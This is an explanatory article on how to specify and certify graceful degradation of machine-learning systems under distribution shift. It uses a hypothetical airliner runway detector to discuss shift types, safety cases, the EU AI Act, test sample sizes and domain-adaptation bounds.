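# Certifying graceful degradation under distribution shift, and how safety cases handle it

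## Accuracy, changed conditions and safety cases: the background

Machine learning produces programs, called models, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Measuring how often a model gives the right answer in conditions like those of its examples is fairly routine, but establishing what it will do when conditions change is much harder. For a machine that can injure people, this matters at least as much. Engineers would like to see graceful degradation, an old term for performance that worsens in limited, foreseeable steps as conditions worsen, with warning and a safe response before it becomes unacceptable.

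### A runway finder that scores 99%

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a camera system that finds the runway while an airliner is landing. A model draws a box around the runway in each camera image, and other software uses the box to work out where the aircraft is. The box is right in 9,900 of 10,000 test images, so the company reports an accuracy of 99%.

This system does not exist, but several groups are working on similar ones. *LARD* (2023), which presents a public dataset of runway images, gives the reasons for building them. Current landing aids for bad weather are expensive to install and maintain, and they reduce the number of landings an airport can handle. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway in the final phase, and a single pilot on a future airliner may have too much to do.

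The company divides its images into training data and test data. Each training image comes with the correct box, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its own boxes fall close to the correct ones. The test images also have known answers, but the company keeps them out of training because a model can do very well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, call performance on unseen inputs the central challenge of verifying a learned model. Two pictures of the same runway look much alike, so a random split would leave near-copies of training images in the test data. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, a larger successor to the 2023 dataset, therefore split the images by airport, with about half the airports for training and half for testing.

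Both groups come from a distribution, which describes how likely each combination of image and right answer is. In the company's distribution, midday approaches in clear air are common, haze is rare and snow never occurs. Peak accuracy is the share of correct outputs on test data from the conditions for which the company built the system, so it is an average over that one distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard mathematics. Let L be 1 when the model's answer f(X) for an image X differs from the right answer Y, and 0 otherwise. The true error rate is the expected value of L over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. The measured error rate is the mean of L over n test images, here 100/10,000, or 1%. As n grows, the measured rate approaches the true one, provided that the test images come from the same distribution.

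A model's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in rare conditions. Suppose 95% of the test images show clear air, where the model is right 99.6% of the time, and 5% show haze, where it is right 87.6% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99.6% + 0.05 × 87.6% = 99.0%. At an airport where half of all approaches are hazy, the same model would score 93.6%, with more than six times as many errors.

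### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers tested a system on and the data it receives in use. The move to the hazy airport is a simple example. Researchers sort shifts by whether the inputs, the right answers, or the link between them has changed.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or appearance (P(X) changes), but the right answer for each input stays the same (P(Y|X) is unchanged). Examples include haze, low sun, a scratched lens and a new type of camera. Fog changes how a runway looks, but the correct output is still a runway in the same place.

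Some covariate shifts that would hardly trouble a person can make a detector perform poorly. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing approaches with five tools, a mix of flight simulators and virtual globes such as Google Earth. A detector they trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the simulators, did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four tools.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a runway detector on deliberately degraded images. They trained a small, fast model on synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, boxed something else or placed the box too loosely. Under this strict scoring, the error rate on the unaltered test images was about 20%. Simulated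 fog at three increasing strengths raised it to 24%, 26% and 29%. Random pixel noise, of the sort a faulty sensor might add, raised it to 32%, 60% and 82%. Fog and noise strengths have no common scale, so the two series can't be compared level by level. Still, the error rate rose gradually with fog and steeply with noise, and neither increase could have been predicted from the original 20%.

A label-frequency shift changes how often each correct answer occurs, but not what the images for each answer look like. Suppose the company chose its test images so that nine in ten contained a runway. In service the system runs for longer, and only half the images contain one. The model has always occasionally drawn a box around a straight stretch of motorway. This was rare in the test, where few images lacked a runway, but it now happens on many flights.

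In a conditional shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, or its probability does. For example, suppose an airport turns a runway into a taxiway but doesn't repaint it for a month. During that month, the view from three kilometres out is the same as in the test images, but the correct answer has changed from "runway" to "no runway".

New classes are right answers that are missing from the model's list. The runway finder can report only a runway or the absence of one, so if a lorry is blocking the tarmac, it cannot give the right answer, "runway, blocked". Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that receives a picture of a fox. They group new classes and changed answers together as semantic shift. The difference matters a lot to anyone who hopes to detect trouble from the camera, because the picture shows the lorry but not the airport's decision about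 its taxiway.

Real changes tend to mix these kinds. The first winter in service could bring snow-covered markings, a closed runway and a snowplough in the same week.

### Graceful degradation, from computers to learned models

The idea of graceful degradation comes from fault-tolerant computing, the engineering of machines that must keep working when a part fails. *Design characteristics of the 9020 system* (Blakeney, Cudney and Eickhorn, 1967) describes an early example, the computer that IBM designed for air traffic control in the United States. A typical installation had three computing units. The workload needed about 300,000 instructions per second and each unit could execute about 160,000, so two units were enough and the third was a spare. When a unit failed, the system had thirty seconds to bring in the spare, and the controllers lost no functions. The designers called this "fail-safe"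 operation. When more units failed than the spares could replace, the machine went into a "fail-soft" mode, in which it cut out the failed units and kept running, but took longer over some functions and dropped some of the less critical ones.

The term "gracefully degrading" was in use by 1975. In *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, Borgerson and Freitas (1975) analysed how such computers could still crash, for example by running out of working parts. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) stated the design principle as shedding non-critical features and preserving critical ones. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) still describes graceful degradation that way.

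In 1980, two professional bodies set up a joint committee on the basic terms of dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) expanded and refined the resulting vocabulary. It distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A fault is a cause, such as a burnt-out circuit. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when users receive incorrect service. A system that loses only some of its services has suffered a partial failure and runs in a "degraded mode".

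Fog doesn't break any part of the runway finder. The camera and processor still work, and the model is the same one that scored 99%. Older work on neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition, excluded this situation from the definition of graceful degradation. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) applies the term to networks whose performance declines in a controlled manner as faults grow more severe, and rejects sensitivity to noisy inputs as a basis for defining fault tolerance. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, describes the newer usage, in which the problem is data far from the training distribution and the aim is to minimize the resulting drop in performance.

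The change of meaning costs the engineer two conveniences. One is the alarm. In the IBM machine every byte of memory carried a parity bit, an extra digit that lets a circuit notice corrupted data, and a failing memory unit could signal an error. A model in fog performs its arithmetic without a slip. The nearest thing it has to an alarm is a confidence score, and Dymond notes that models often attach high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images. The usual formula, called softmax, helps to explain why. It turns the raw scores z for the possible answers into numbers that add up to one:

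p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

With two possible answers and raw scores of 6 and 0, the confidence in the leading answer is 99.8%. The formula compares the listed answers and has no term for how far the image lies from anything in the training data. If fog distorts the raw scores, it also distorts the confidence.

IBM's engineers could also list the system's degraded modes in advance. They knew, for example, that losing a computing unit would reduce speed but not storage. Fog varies continuously, and so does its effect on a model's performance, so that effect does not divide naturally into a similar list of modes.

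Avizienis and colleagues count mistakes in development as faults, and they call a fault dormant until it causes an error. On that reading, a lack of foggy training images is a dormant fault, present all along, that the first foggy approach activates. The reading is fair but gives the engineer little help because, as Dario and colleagues point out, the inputs that trigger such a fault are hard to find, especially when they look ordinary.

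If the runway finder degraded gracefully, its boxes would become looser and its confidence would fall as the fog thickened. The system would alert the crew and hand over while the aircraft was still high enough to break off the landing. A gradual decline in accuracy would satisfy Dymond's definition even if the system gave no warning, but a crew that trusted the box would be no better off.

### Certification, safety cases and operating conditions

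Certification is the formal decision by an authorized body that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. For airliners, that body is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States. The company's confidence in its runway finder therefore matters little. Somebody has to write down what the system must do, and the company has to produce evidence that will persuade people who did not build it.

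A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Ashmore and colleagues use the broader term "assurance case" for an explanation of why people can trust a system in its intended application. A test score can be evidence in such a case, but it cannot replace the argument. An argument from "9,900 of 10,000 boxes were right" to "the aircraft will not descend towards a motorway" also needs claims about the rest of the software, what the crew will do, and how closely the test images resemble the approaches flown next winter.

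The operational design domain, or ODD, is the written list of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. Dario and colleagues trace the term to automated driving. EASA later adapted it for machine-learning components, giving limits on environment, geography and time of day as examples. Bougacha and colleagues describe an ODD for runway detection. The aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the landing threshold and within 3 degrees of the centreline on either side. The runway must have the row of white stripes that pilots call the piano. The weather must be good, because some of the tools that generated the images cannot render night or bad weather. Pilots do land at night and in rain, so this limit reflects the available data rather than the conditions in which pilots land.

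Training data can fall outside a written ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of the original LARD dataset against their own approach limits, only about 64% fell inside. The same paper acknowledges that asking for a full list of operating conditions is awkward, because engineers often turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot provide one. Distribution shift can also happen inside the ODD. For example, an airport with unusually pale concrete may meet every condition in the runway finder's ODD and still look unlike anything in its training images.

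The company knows roughly what to bring to the authority to support the 99% figure: an ODD, a set of images from within it that were not used in training, and a count of how many the runway finder gets right. There is no equally settled evidence for the claim that the runway finder will get worse slowly, noticeably and safely when conditions change. What would someone have to show to certify that claim too?

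## What a requirement for graceful degradation has to say

Before collecting evidence that the runway finder gets worse slowly, noticeably and safely, somebody has to turn those words into a requirement that a system can fail. An accuracy requirement fits in one sentence: in at least 99% of approaches like those in the company's test set, the system shall have a correct box around the runway by the time the aircraft is 1,000 metres short of it. It has a metric (a correct box by 1,000 metres), a threshold (99%) and a test distribution (the mix of airports, weather and light in the test set).

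The test distribution is the part of the requirement that is unfamiliar to a software engineer. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and noted that specifications used to cover only program code. Specifications for a learned system also have to cover the data and the learning process.

### The five extra parts, written out for the runway finder

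A degradation requirement needs a metric too, and five further things. For the runway finder, the company might write:

1. Shifts covered: fog, haze and rain, at any airport inside the ODD. Snow, a dirty lens and runways that have changed their use are excluded.
2. Severity: visibility in metres, as instruments beside the runway measure it, in five levels from "over 5,000" down to "1,000 to 1,500".
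3. Permitted loss: the system may miss the runway (have no correct box by 1,000 metres) in at most 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15% of approaches at the five levels.
4. Notice: in at least 99% of the approaches it misses, the system warns the crew before the aircraft reaches 1,000 metres. It gives a false warning in at most 1% of the others.
5. Response: within one second of the warning, the system withdraws its box from the other software and tells the crew to use another landing aid or break off. It does not bring the box back during that approach.

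The figures are fictional, but a real requirement would need figures in the same places.

The list of shifts must be finite, because no model can cope with every shift. Any answer a model gives for a picture would be wrong in some possible world, as with the unrepainted taxiway. The company therefore excludes such changes from the list and must handle them another way, such as by checking the airport's notices to pilots. But a list includes only the changes somebody thought of. *RELAX*, which presents a language for requirements that may change while a system is running, gives the example of a space probe whose goals change mid-flight when a scientific opportunity arises. The probe's designers may be unable to list all the alternatives beforehand.

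Visibility in metres is a useful scale of severity because people can measure it on the day and compare it with the test conditions. A simulator's "fog strength 3" doesn't correspond to anything they can measure at a real airport. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same problem in the benchmarks it compares for systems that learn by trial and error. Their difficulty labels describe settings of one particular environment and don't define a common degree of shift.

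That work also shows why the permitted loss should be an absolute miss rate. For one benchmark it calculates degradation relative to a score from training:

degradation = (training reference − evaluation score) / training reference × 100%

The raw scores are kept alongside the relative loss, because a smaller loss does not necessarily mean better performance. For example, a detector that found the runway in only half of approaches in every kind of weather would have zero degradation.

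How early the system must detect a shift depends on how much time the crew have. The ODD that Bougacha and colleagues describe begins 6,000 metres out. At 70 metres per second, a plausible speed for a landing airliner, the aircraft reaches the 1,000-metre point 71 seconds later. Some monitors need far more data than they could collect in that time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer when they are unsure. In its monitoring test, 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of a conditional shift of 2.5% severity. If a monitor on the runway finder needed 2,000 images, at ten a second, it would take 200 seconds to produce a result, and the aircraft would already be on the ground. The same issue applies to road vehicles, and American regulators have asked Tesla about its detection and warning times.

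A requirement also has to limit how often the system declines to answer, because a system can satisfy any limit on wrong answers by never answering. *Available Guardrails* measured how many answers a model has to give up to keep the rest good. After a conditional shift of 5% severity, readjusting the model with freshly labelled data brought its precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, back to 0.913, but roughly halved the share of cases it answered. At 10% severity, the readjusted model declined every case. The company's requirement guards against this by counting an approach without a box as a miss, which uses up the same allowance as a wrong answer.

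A system can also respond without handing over completely. Dymond describes a disaster-response drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami. When it meets unfamiliar scenes, it could recommend that people catalogue the area by hand, or it could report that land is flooded without naming what lies underneath. A runway finder might likewise report "runway ahead, position uncertain". That would help a pilot but not an autopilot, so the requirement has to specify who or what receives the reduced answer.

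### Two detectors and a cliff

Suppose the company has two candidate detectors and has tested both at all five levels.

| Visibility (metres) | Share of approaches | A misses | B misses | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 2.5% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 1,500 to 2,000 | 1% | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 0.5% | 60% | 12% | 15% |

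On average, A misses 0.97% of all approaches and B misses 1.25%, so only A meets the accuracy requirement of 99%. A company that compared averages would choose A. But A fails the degradation requirement, which B meets, because A's performance drops sharply at the last level.

If the airline opens a route to a foggy coast, and the worst level rises from 0.5% to 10% of approaches while the other four shrink in proportion, A misses 6.6% and B misses 2.3%. A much smaller change would also reverse the ranking. B moves ahead once the worst level makes up about 1.1% of approaches, and one bad winter could double the 0.5% frequency on which the original average depended.

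Averaging a model's scores on a corruption benchmark can hide a cliff. Such a benchmark takes ordinary test images, adds damage such as blur, noise and artificial fog at several strengths, and scores the model on each combination. Suppose a benchmark has fifteen kinds of damage at five strengths, which makes 75 combinations. On 74 of them A misses 5% and B misses 6%, and in the thickest fog they miss 60% and 12% as before. The averages are (74 × 5 + 60)/75 = 5.7% for A and (74 × 6 + 12)/75 = 6.1% for B. A again has the better average, because its cliff affects only one of the 75 scores.

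An equally weighted average over only the five fog levels would rank B first, with a miss rate of 5.2% against A's 14.5%. But it could not distinguish A from a detector that missed 14.5% at every level, and a crew would need to treat the two very differently. No average can reveal a sudden drop in performance beyond the strongest fog in the benchmark either. The company needs the separate rows of the table, whatever else it calculates from them and however many test images each row takes.

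There is still a reasonable case for choosing A if the company removes the worst level from the ODD. A then misses 0.67% of the remaining approaches and B misses 1.20%, and A's sharp drop in performance occurs only in weather where nobody should be using it. But that choice relies entirely on parts 4 and 5 of the requirement, since the aircraft must recognise the fifth level in time and stop using the box. With B, a late warning does much less harm. The company therefore has to set the permitted loss and the quality of the warning together, because the required level of safety depends on both.

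### Attempts at a formal definition

Computer scientists had a formal way of specifying graceful degradation long before anyone wanted to apply the idea to learned models. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed the "relaxation lattice", a family of specifications ordered by strictness. Each specification belongs to a set of constraints, and the stronger the set, the stricter the specification. While a program can satisfy its strongest set of constraints, it meets its preferred specification. When a change in the environment forces it down to a weaker set, it may do things that the preferred specification forbids. In symbols, for two sets of constraints C and D:

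if C contains D, then allowed(C) is a subset of allowed(D)

Suppose a taxi firm keeps its list of calls on several linked computers. Normally each call goes to exactly one cab. If the link fails, the computers can no longer share records of which calls have been assigned, so the firm falls back on a weaker rule, under which two cabs may turn up for the same passenger but no call may go unanswered. The firm has decided in advance how its service may get worse.

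For the runway finder, the two constraints "visibility is at least 1,500 metres" and "the lens is clean" give four specifications. When both constraints hold, the box must be tight and early. It may be late in fog and loose behind a dirty lens. When both constraints fail, it may be late, loose or absent. Neither of the two middle specifications is stricter than the other, so the four form a lattice rather than a single ranking. Shelton and Koopman presented this method in 2002 as current practice for specifying graceful degradation. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and ten independent constraints can produce 1,024.

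A lattice corresponds to parts 1 and 3 of the runway requirement, the shifts covered and the permitted loss, and it gives a rough ordering instead of a scale of severity. Engineers still have to choose the constraints. Each constraint either holds or fails, so someone must set a threshold for a continuous quantity such as visibility. Each specification also classifies behaviour as allowed or forbidden, but a learned detector will occasionally break a rule such as "always find the runway", even in clear air. Engineers could write miss rates into each specification, but they would then need statistical evidence that the detector meets them. The lattice can specify which behaviour is acceptable in fog, but it doesn't give the aircraft a way to detect that it has entered fog or set a deadline for detecting it.

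A newer rule, robust satisficing, deals with the permitted loss numerically. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses it. The engineer sets a baseline loss τ, and the expected loss under any other distribution Q may exceed τ only in proportion to the distance of Q from the nominal distribution P:

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × distance(Q, P)

The constant k is called the fragility. For the two detectors, we can set τ to each one's current average miss rate and measure distance as the share of approaches that move to another visibility level. The worst move is from the clearest level to the foggiest. Each percentage point of approaches that shifts this way adds 0.595 points to A's miss rate (60 − 0.5, divided by 100) and 0.11 points to B's, so A is more than five times as fragile. The paper describes a general trade-off in which demanding a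 lower baseline loss usually brings greater fragility.

This is the closest thing to a formula for "worsens in limited steps", but the engineer still has to choose which distance to use, which is the hardest choice, and the result depends on it. The rule also limits an average over a whole distribution, so A's 60% at the foggiest level barely affects that average if the level stays rare. The rule does not cover warning or response.

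Dymond's definition for machine learning is more recent than the other two but less formal. Minimising the drop in performance is a sensible aim for a researcher, but a certifying authority could not use the definition as it stands, because it sets no limit on the drop and so no system could fail it. It also sets no scale for distance from the training data.

Dymond is more useful on warnings. One of the survey's measures, the E99 error, is the error rate among answers to which a model attaches 99% certainty. Applied to foggy approaches, it would show how often the runway finder is confidently wrong, the situation a crew can do least about. The survey also separates "known unknowns", unfamiliar data of a kind the designers foresaw, from "unknown unknowns". Methods that only report uncertainty can often help with both, while adapting a model to new surroundings generally requires someone to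 have foreseen them. A requirement could therefore call for warnings about a wider set of shifts than those for which it limits the loss. The runway requirement above does not do this but probably should.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them, but there is no matching duty to declare a level of robustness. For robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment.

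Under such a rule, the maker of detector A would declare an accuracy of 99.0% and the maker of B 98.8%. A buyer who compared these figures would pick A, which misses 60% of runways in thick fog.

The mention of the environment touches on part 1 of the five-part requirement, but the article sets no scale of severity, permitted loss or warning time. It does mention a response, in that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". This is the older idea of graceful degradation, which dates from when systems carried spare computing units. It works against broken parts, but two copies of detector A would both miss the same foggy runway.

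A single law covering both recruitment software and medical devices could hardly set miss rates for fog. The article leaves measurement to others and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness as well as accuracy. *Recital 74*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers more broadly to declaring the expected level of "performance metrics". Still, the Act could have required each provider to declare its own robustness limits without prescribing what they should be.

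The Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under section A of Annex I. Civil aviation is in section B, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the runway finder.

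The detail should come from harmonised standards. A company that follows these European technical standards is presumed to comply. In February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness and was about to go to the Commission, before public consultation. By July, that draft's number belonged to a standard on transparency, and the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, had no separate part for either accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, the German standards body opened one project for accuracy and another for robustness, both under the title *AI trustworthiness framework*.

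European standards work is further along on accuracy than on robustness. The July list includes a European draft on evaluating accurate computer vision systems but no European counterpart for robustness, although the international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. A provider preparing for December 2027 has a legal duty to make its system robust, but so far no harmonised standard specifies which shifts to cover or how much performance loss is acceptable.

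## Why tests that support an accuracy figure do not support a degradation claim

The company can still adopt the five-part requirement as its own and try to show that the runway finder meets it. Its engineers know how to support the accuracy requirement with tests, so they will probably try the same method. That method depends on an assumption about where the test cases come from, and the assumption does not hold for most of a degradation claim.

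### The 3/n rule

Suppose the runway finder misses the runway in a share p of all approaches. The company tests it on n approaches, which it has drawn independently from the conditions of use. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

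Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 tests. The exact equation gives 299, because 0.99^299 is 0.0495 and 0.99^298 is just over 0.05. A system that misses more than 1% of runways would get through 299 tests without a miss less than one time in twenty.

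The method still works when there are a few misses. If 100 boxes are wrong in 10,000 independent images, the same reasoning, with a longer sum, gives an upper bound of 1.18% on the error rate. The company's peak accuracy is then 99%, and its assured performance, the level that the evidence supports at a stated confidence, is 98.8%.

It is easy to lose independence between tests. For example, 30 recorded approaches with ten images each provide 300 images, but if the images from each approach succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails then rises to 9.5%.

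The test approaches also have to come from the same distribution as the approaches in service. Tamang and colleagues call this condition, together with independence, the i.i.d. hypothesis ("independent and identically distributed"). If it holds, the 3/n rule requires no knowledge of the model or of how many kinds of weather exist. Haze, low sun and wet concrete then turn up in the test about as often as in service, so 299 approaches can represent the whole mix.

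However, the tests represent operating conditions only as a mix of visibility levels. A degradation requirement limits the misses at each level, no matter how rarely that level occurs. The foggiest level makes up 0.5% of approaches, so the company should expect it in only one or two of 299 tests.

### 240 combinations of conditions

One remedy is to test each condition separately. The company's requirement has five levels of visibility. Fog may do more harm at dusk, on a wet runway or through a scratched lens, so suppose the company also distinguishes four kinds of light, four states of the runway surface and three degrees of camera wear. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations. For simplicity, assume the limit is 1% in each.

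At 299 tests per combination, the company needs 71,760 approaches. That would be enough if it committed to making no claim unless all 240 combinations passed without a miss, since any one bad combination would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing. But hardly any real detector would pass all 240. A detector that missed only 0.1% of runways in every combination would have a 26% chance of at least one miss in each set of 299 tests, and almost no chance of completing all 240 sets without a miss.

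The company would more likely approve the combinations that passed and leave the rest out of the ODD. Each bad combination then gets its own chance to pass by luck. If the true miss rate were just over 1% everywhere, about 12 of the 240 would pass. To be 95% confident that no bad combination gets onto the approved list, the company can divide its 5% allowance equally among the 240:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05/240, which gives n = 844

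Requiring 844 tests without a miss in each of 240 combinations takes 202,560 approaches in total. Even with that many tests, the detector that misses only 0.1% of runways would pass in about 43% of the combinations. A sensible company would therefore plan larger samples and allow a few misses.

Some combinations are rarer than others in ordinary traffic. If a combination occurs once in 10,000 approaches, collecting its 844 tests takes about 8.4 million approaches. An airline that recorded 1,000 landings a day would need 23 years.

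The company's requirement allows higher miss rates in fog, up to 15%, and using those limits cuts the total to 75,072 tests. Each of the foggiest combinations then needs only 53 tests in a row without a miss. Detector B meets its limit in the thickest fog, where it misses 12% of runways, but it would have only about one chance in 900 of passing all 53 tests.

Warnings are even harder to test. The system must warn in at least 99% of the approaches it misses, so only misses can be used to test this requirement. B misses 1.25% of approaches on average, so the company would need about 23,900 approaches to collect 299 misses. A detector with a tenth of B's miss rate would need ten times as many approaches, so improving the detector makes its warnings harder to verify.

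A simulator would make this testing easier because it can produce any combination on demand, and 202,560 rendered approaches is a realistic number. But those tests would support a claim only about rendered fog. Bougacha and colleagues' X-Plane detector did poorly even on images from other tools, and the step from a simulator to a real camera may well be larger.

The company could also assume some structure, for example that the effects of fog, light, surface and wear add up. Then 13 numbers would describe all 240 miss rates, one baseline and 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 differences from it, and the company could learn much about rare combinations from tests in common ones. This is a reasonable engineering judgement in many settings, but the company would overlook a cliff that appears only when thick fog and low sun occur together, unless it tested in that combination.

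### Conditions missing from the list

All 240 combinations consist of conditions that somebody thought of. The company has no samples from any other condition, so the only upper bound it can put on the miss rate there is 100%.

Ordinary test data contain some information about conditions that are absent from them. Suppose none of 10,000 independent approaches involved volcanic ash. The 3/n rule then gives 95% confidence that ash occurs in at most 0.03% of approaches from that distribution. Even if the runway finder failed on every approach in ash, this would add at most 0.03 percentage points to the average miss rate, so the accuracy claim would still hold. But the 0.03% bound does not support any claim about how the system degrades in ash, and it no longer holds after an eruption.

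### A bound from the distance between distributions

If testing can't reach the new conditions, it might still be possible to bound the loss by measuring how far they are from the old ones. Score each output as right or wrong, and let E be the set of all pairs of image and right answer for which the model is wrong. The old error rate is the probability of E under the old distribution P, and the new error rate is its probability under the new distribution Q. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event at all. Since E is one such event, Q(E) − P(E) cannot exceed TV, and so

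new error ≤ old error + TV(P, Q)

If the old error is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the new error is at most 6%. This bound holds for every model and every kind of shift, including changes in the right answers.

The bound is also very crude. When the airline opened its route to the foggy coast, the foggiest level rose from 0.5% to 10% of approaches, which is a distance of 0.095, so the bound is 10.5% for detector A and 10.8% for detector B. Their actual miss rates there were 6.6% and 2.3%. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the detectors in the wrong order because all they use about each detector is its old average miss rate.

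A more basic problem is that the company can't measure the distance. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of this bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers. It notes that finite samples are not enough to accurately estimate the distance between arbitrary distributions.

Even a known distance can be useless. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, note that total variation reaches its maximum of 1 when the old and new inputs do not overlap. A new camera that slightly tinted every image could have this effect, and the bound would then allow an error rate of 100%. Kumar and colleagues instead use a distance based on how much each image has changed, which lets them prove guarantees over limited sets of shifts.

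### A distance that unlabelled images can reveal

The main bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* replaces total variation with a smaller distance that engineers can estimate without knowing the right answers. Let H be the family of detectors that the training method can produce, and let h be the one the company chose. Leaving aside an allowance for limited samples, the bound is

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + ½d + λ

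The old error is the ordinary test result.

The term ½d measures how much the change in the images could matter to detectors in the family H. Any two detectors in H disagree on some share of the old images and some share of the new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs. If two detectors gave the same answers on the old images but often disagree in fog, the distance d is large. Counting disagreements doesn't require labelled images.

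The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single detector in the family could achieve across both sets of conditions:

λ = the minimum, over all h′ in H, of old error(h′) + new error(h′)

The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the detector that achieves this minimum. When h is wrong on a new image, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new images. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old images by at most ½d. They disagree on an old image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the old rate is at most old error(h) + old error(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the three terms.

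Suppose the test error is 1% and ½d is 4%. The error in the new conditions is then at most 5% + λ. If some detector in the family has errors in the two conditions that add up to 1%, the limit is 6%. But calculating λ requires the error of h* in the new conditions, and measuring that requires correct labels for images from those conditions. The company doesn't have these labels. If it did, it could measure the error of h in the new conditions directly and wouldn't need the bound.

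Assuming that λ is small means assuming that the most troublesome shifts won't occur. If both sets of images show only the unrepainted taxiway, they match, so d is zero. But every detector that is right before the change is wrong after it, so λ is 1. The detector then fails every time after the change, even though the two terms that the company can measure look excellent.

Even the measurable distance needs an allowance for limited samples, which grows with the flexibility of the family. This flexibility is measured by the family's VC dimension, the largest number of images to which it can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. For a very inflexible family with a VC dimension of 10, and 10,000 unlabelled images from each set of conditions, the allowance at 95% confidence is already 57 percentage points. With the same number of images, the allowance would be larger for neural networks,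 which have far higher VC dimensions.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

No cleverer formula can get rid of λ, because the necessary information is missing from the data. The standard proof compares two possible worlds.

In two possible worlds, a company has the same runway detector and the same labelled images from the old conditions. Aircraft then begin flying to a new airport, where their cameras record the same unlabelled images of a painted strip. The strip is a runway in one world, but in the other the airport turned it into a taxiway last week. The detector reports a runway every time, so its error rate at the new airport is 0% in the first world and 100% in the second.

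A method that estimates the error without new labels can use only the detector, the old data and the new images. These are identical in the two worlds, so the method gives the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. More unlabeled images would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Randomizing the method would not help either, because its estimates would have the same distribution in both.

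*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) applies this construction to learning. It shows that an algorithm with labelled old data and unlabelled new data can still have an error rate of 50% or more at least half the time. This can happen even under covariate shift, and even when the old and new inputs are very close by the measure d.

The covariate-shift assumption is weaker than it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, inputs are points on a line. The old ones fall on odd multiples of a tiny step, where the right answer is always 0, and the new ones fall on even multiples, where it is always 1. The right answer for each point never changes, so the assumption holds. But no point occurs in both sets, so knowing the old answers doesn't help predict the new ones. Camera images almost never repeat pixel for pixel either. To learn anything about new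 images from old ones, the company has to assume that similar images have similar answers and decide what counts as similar.

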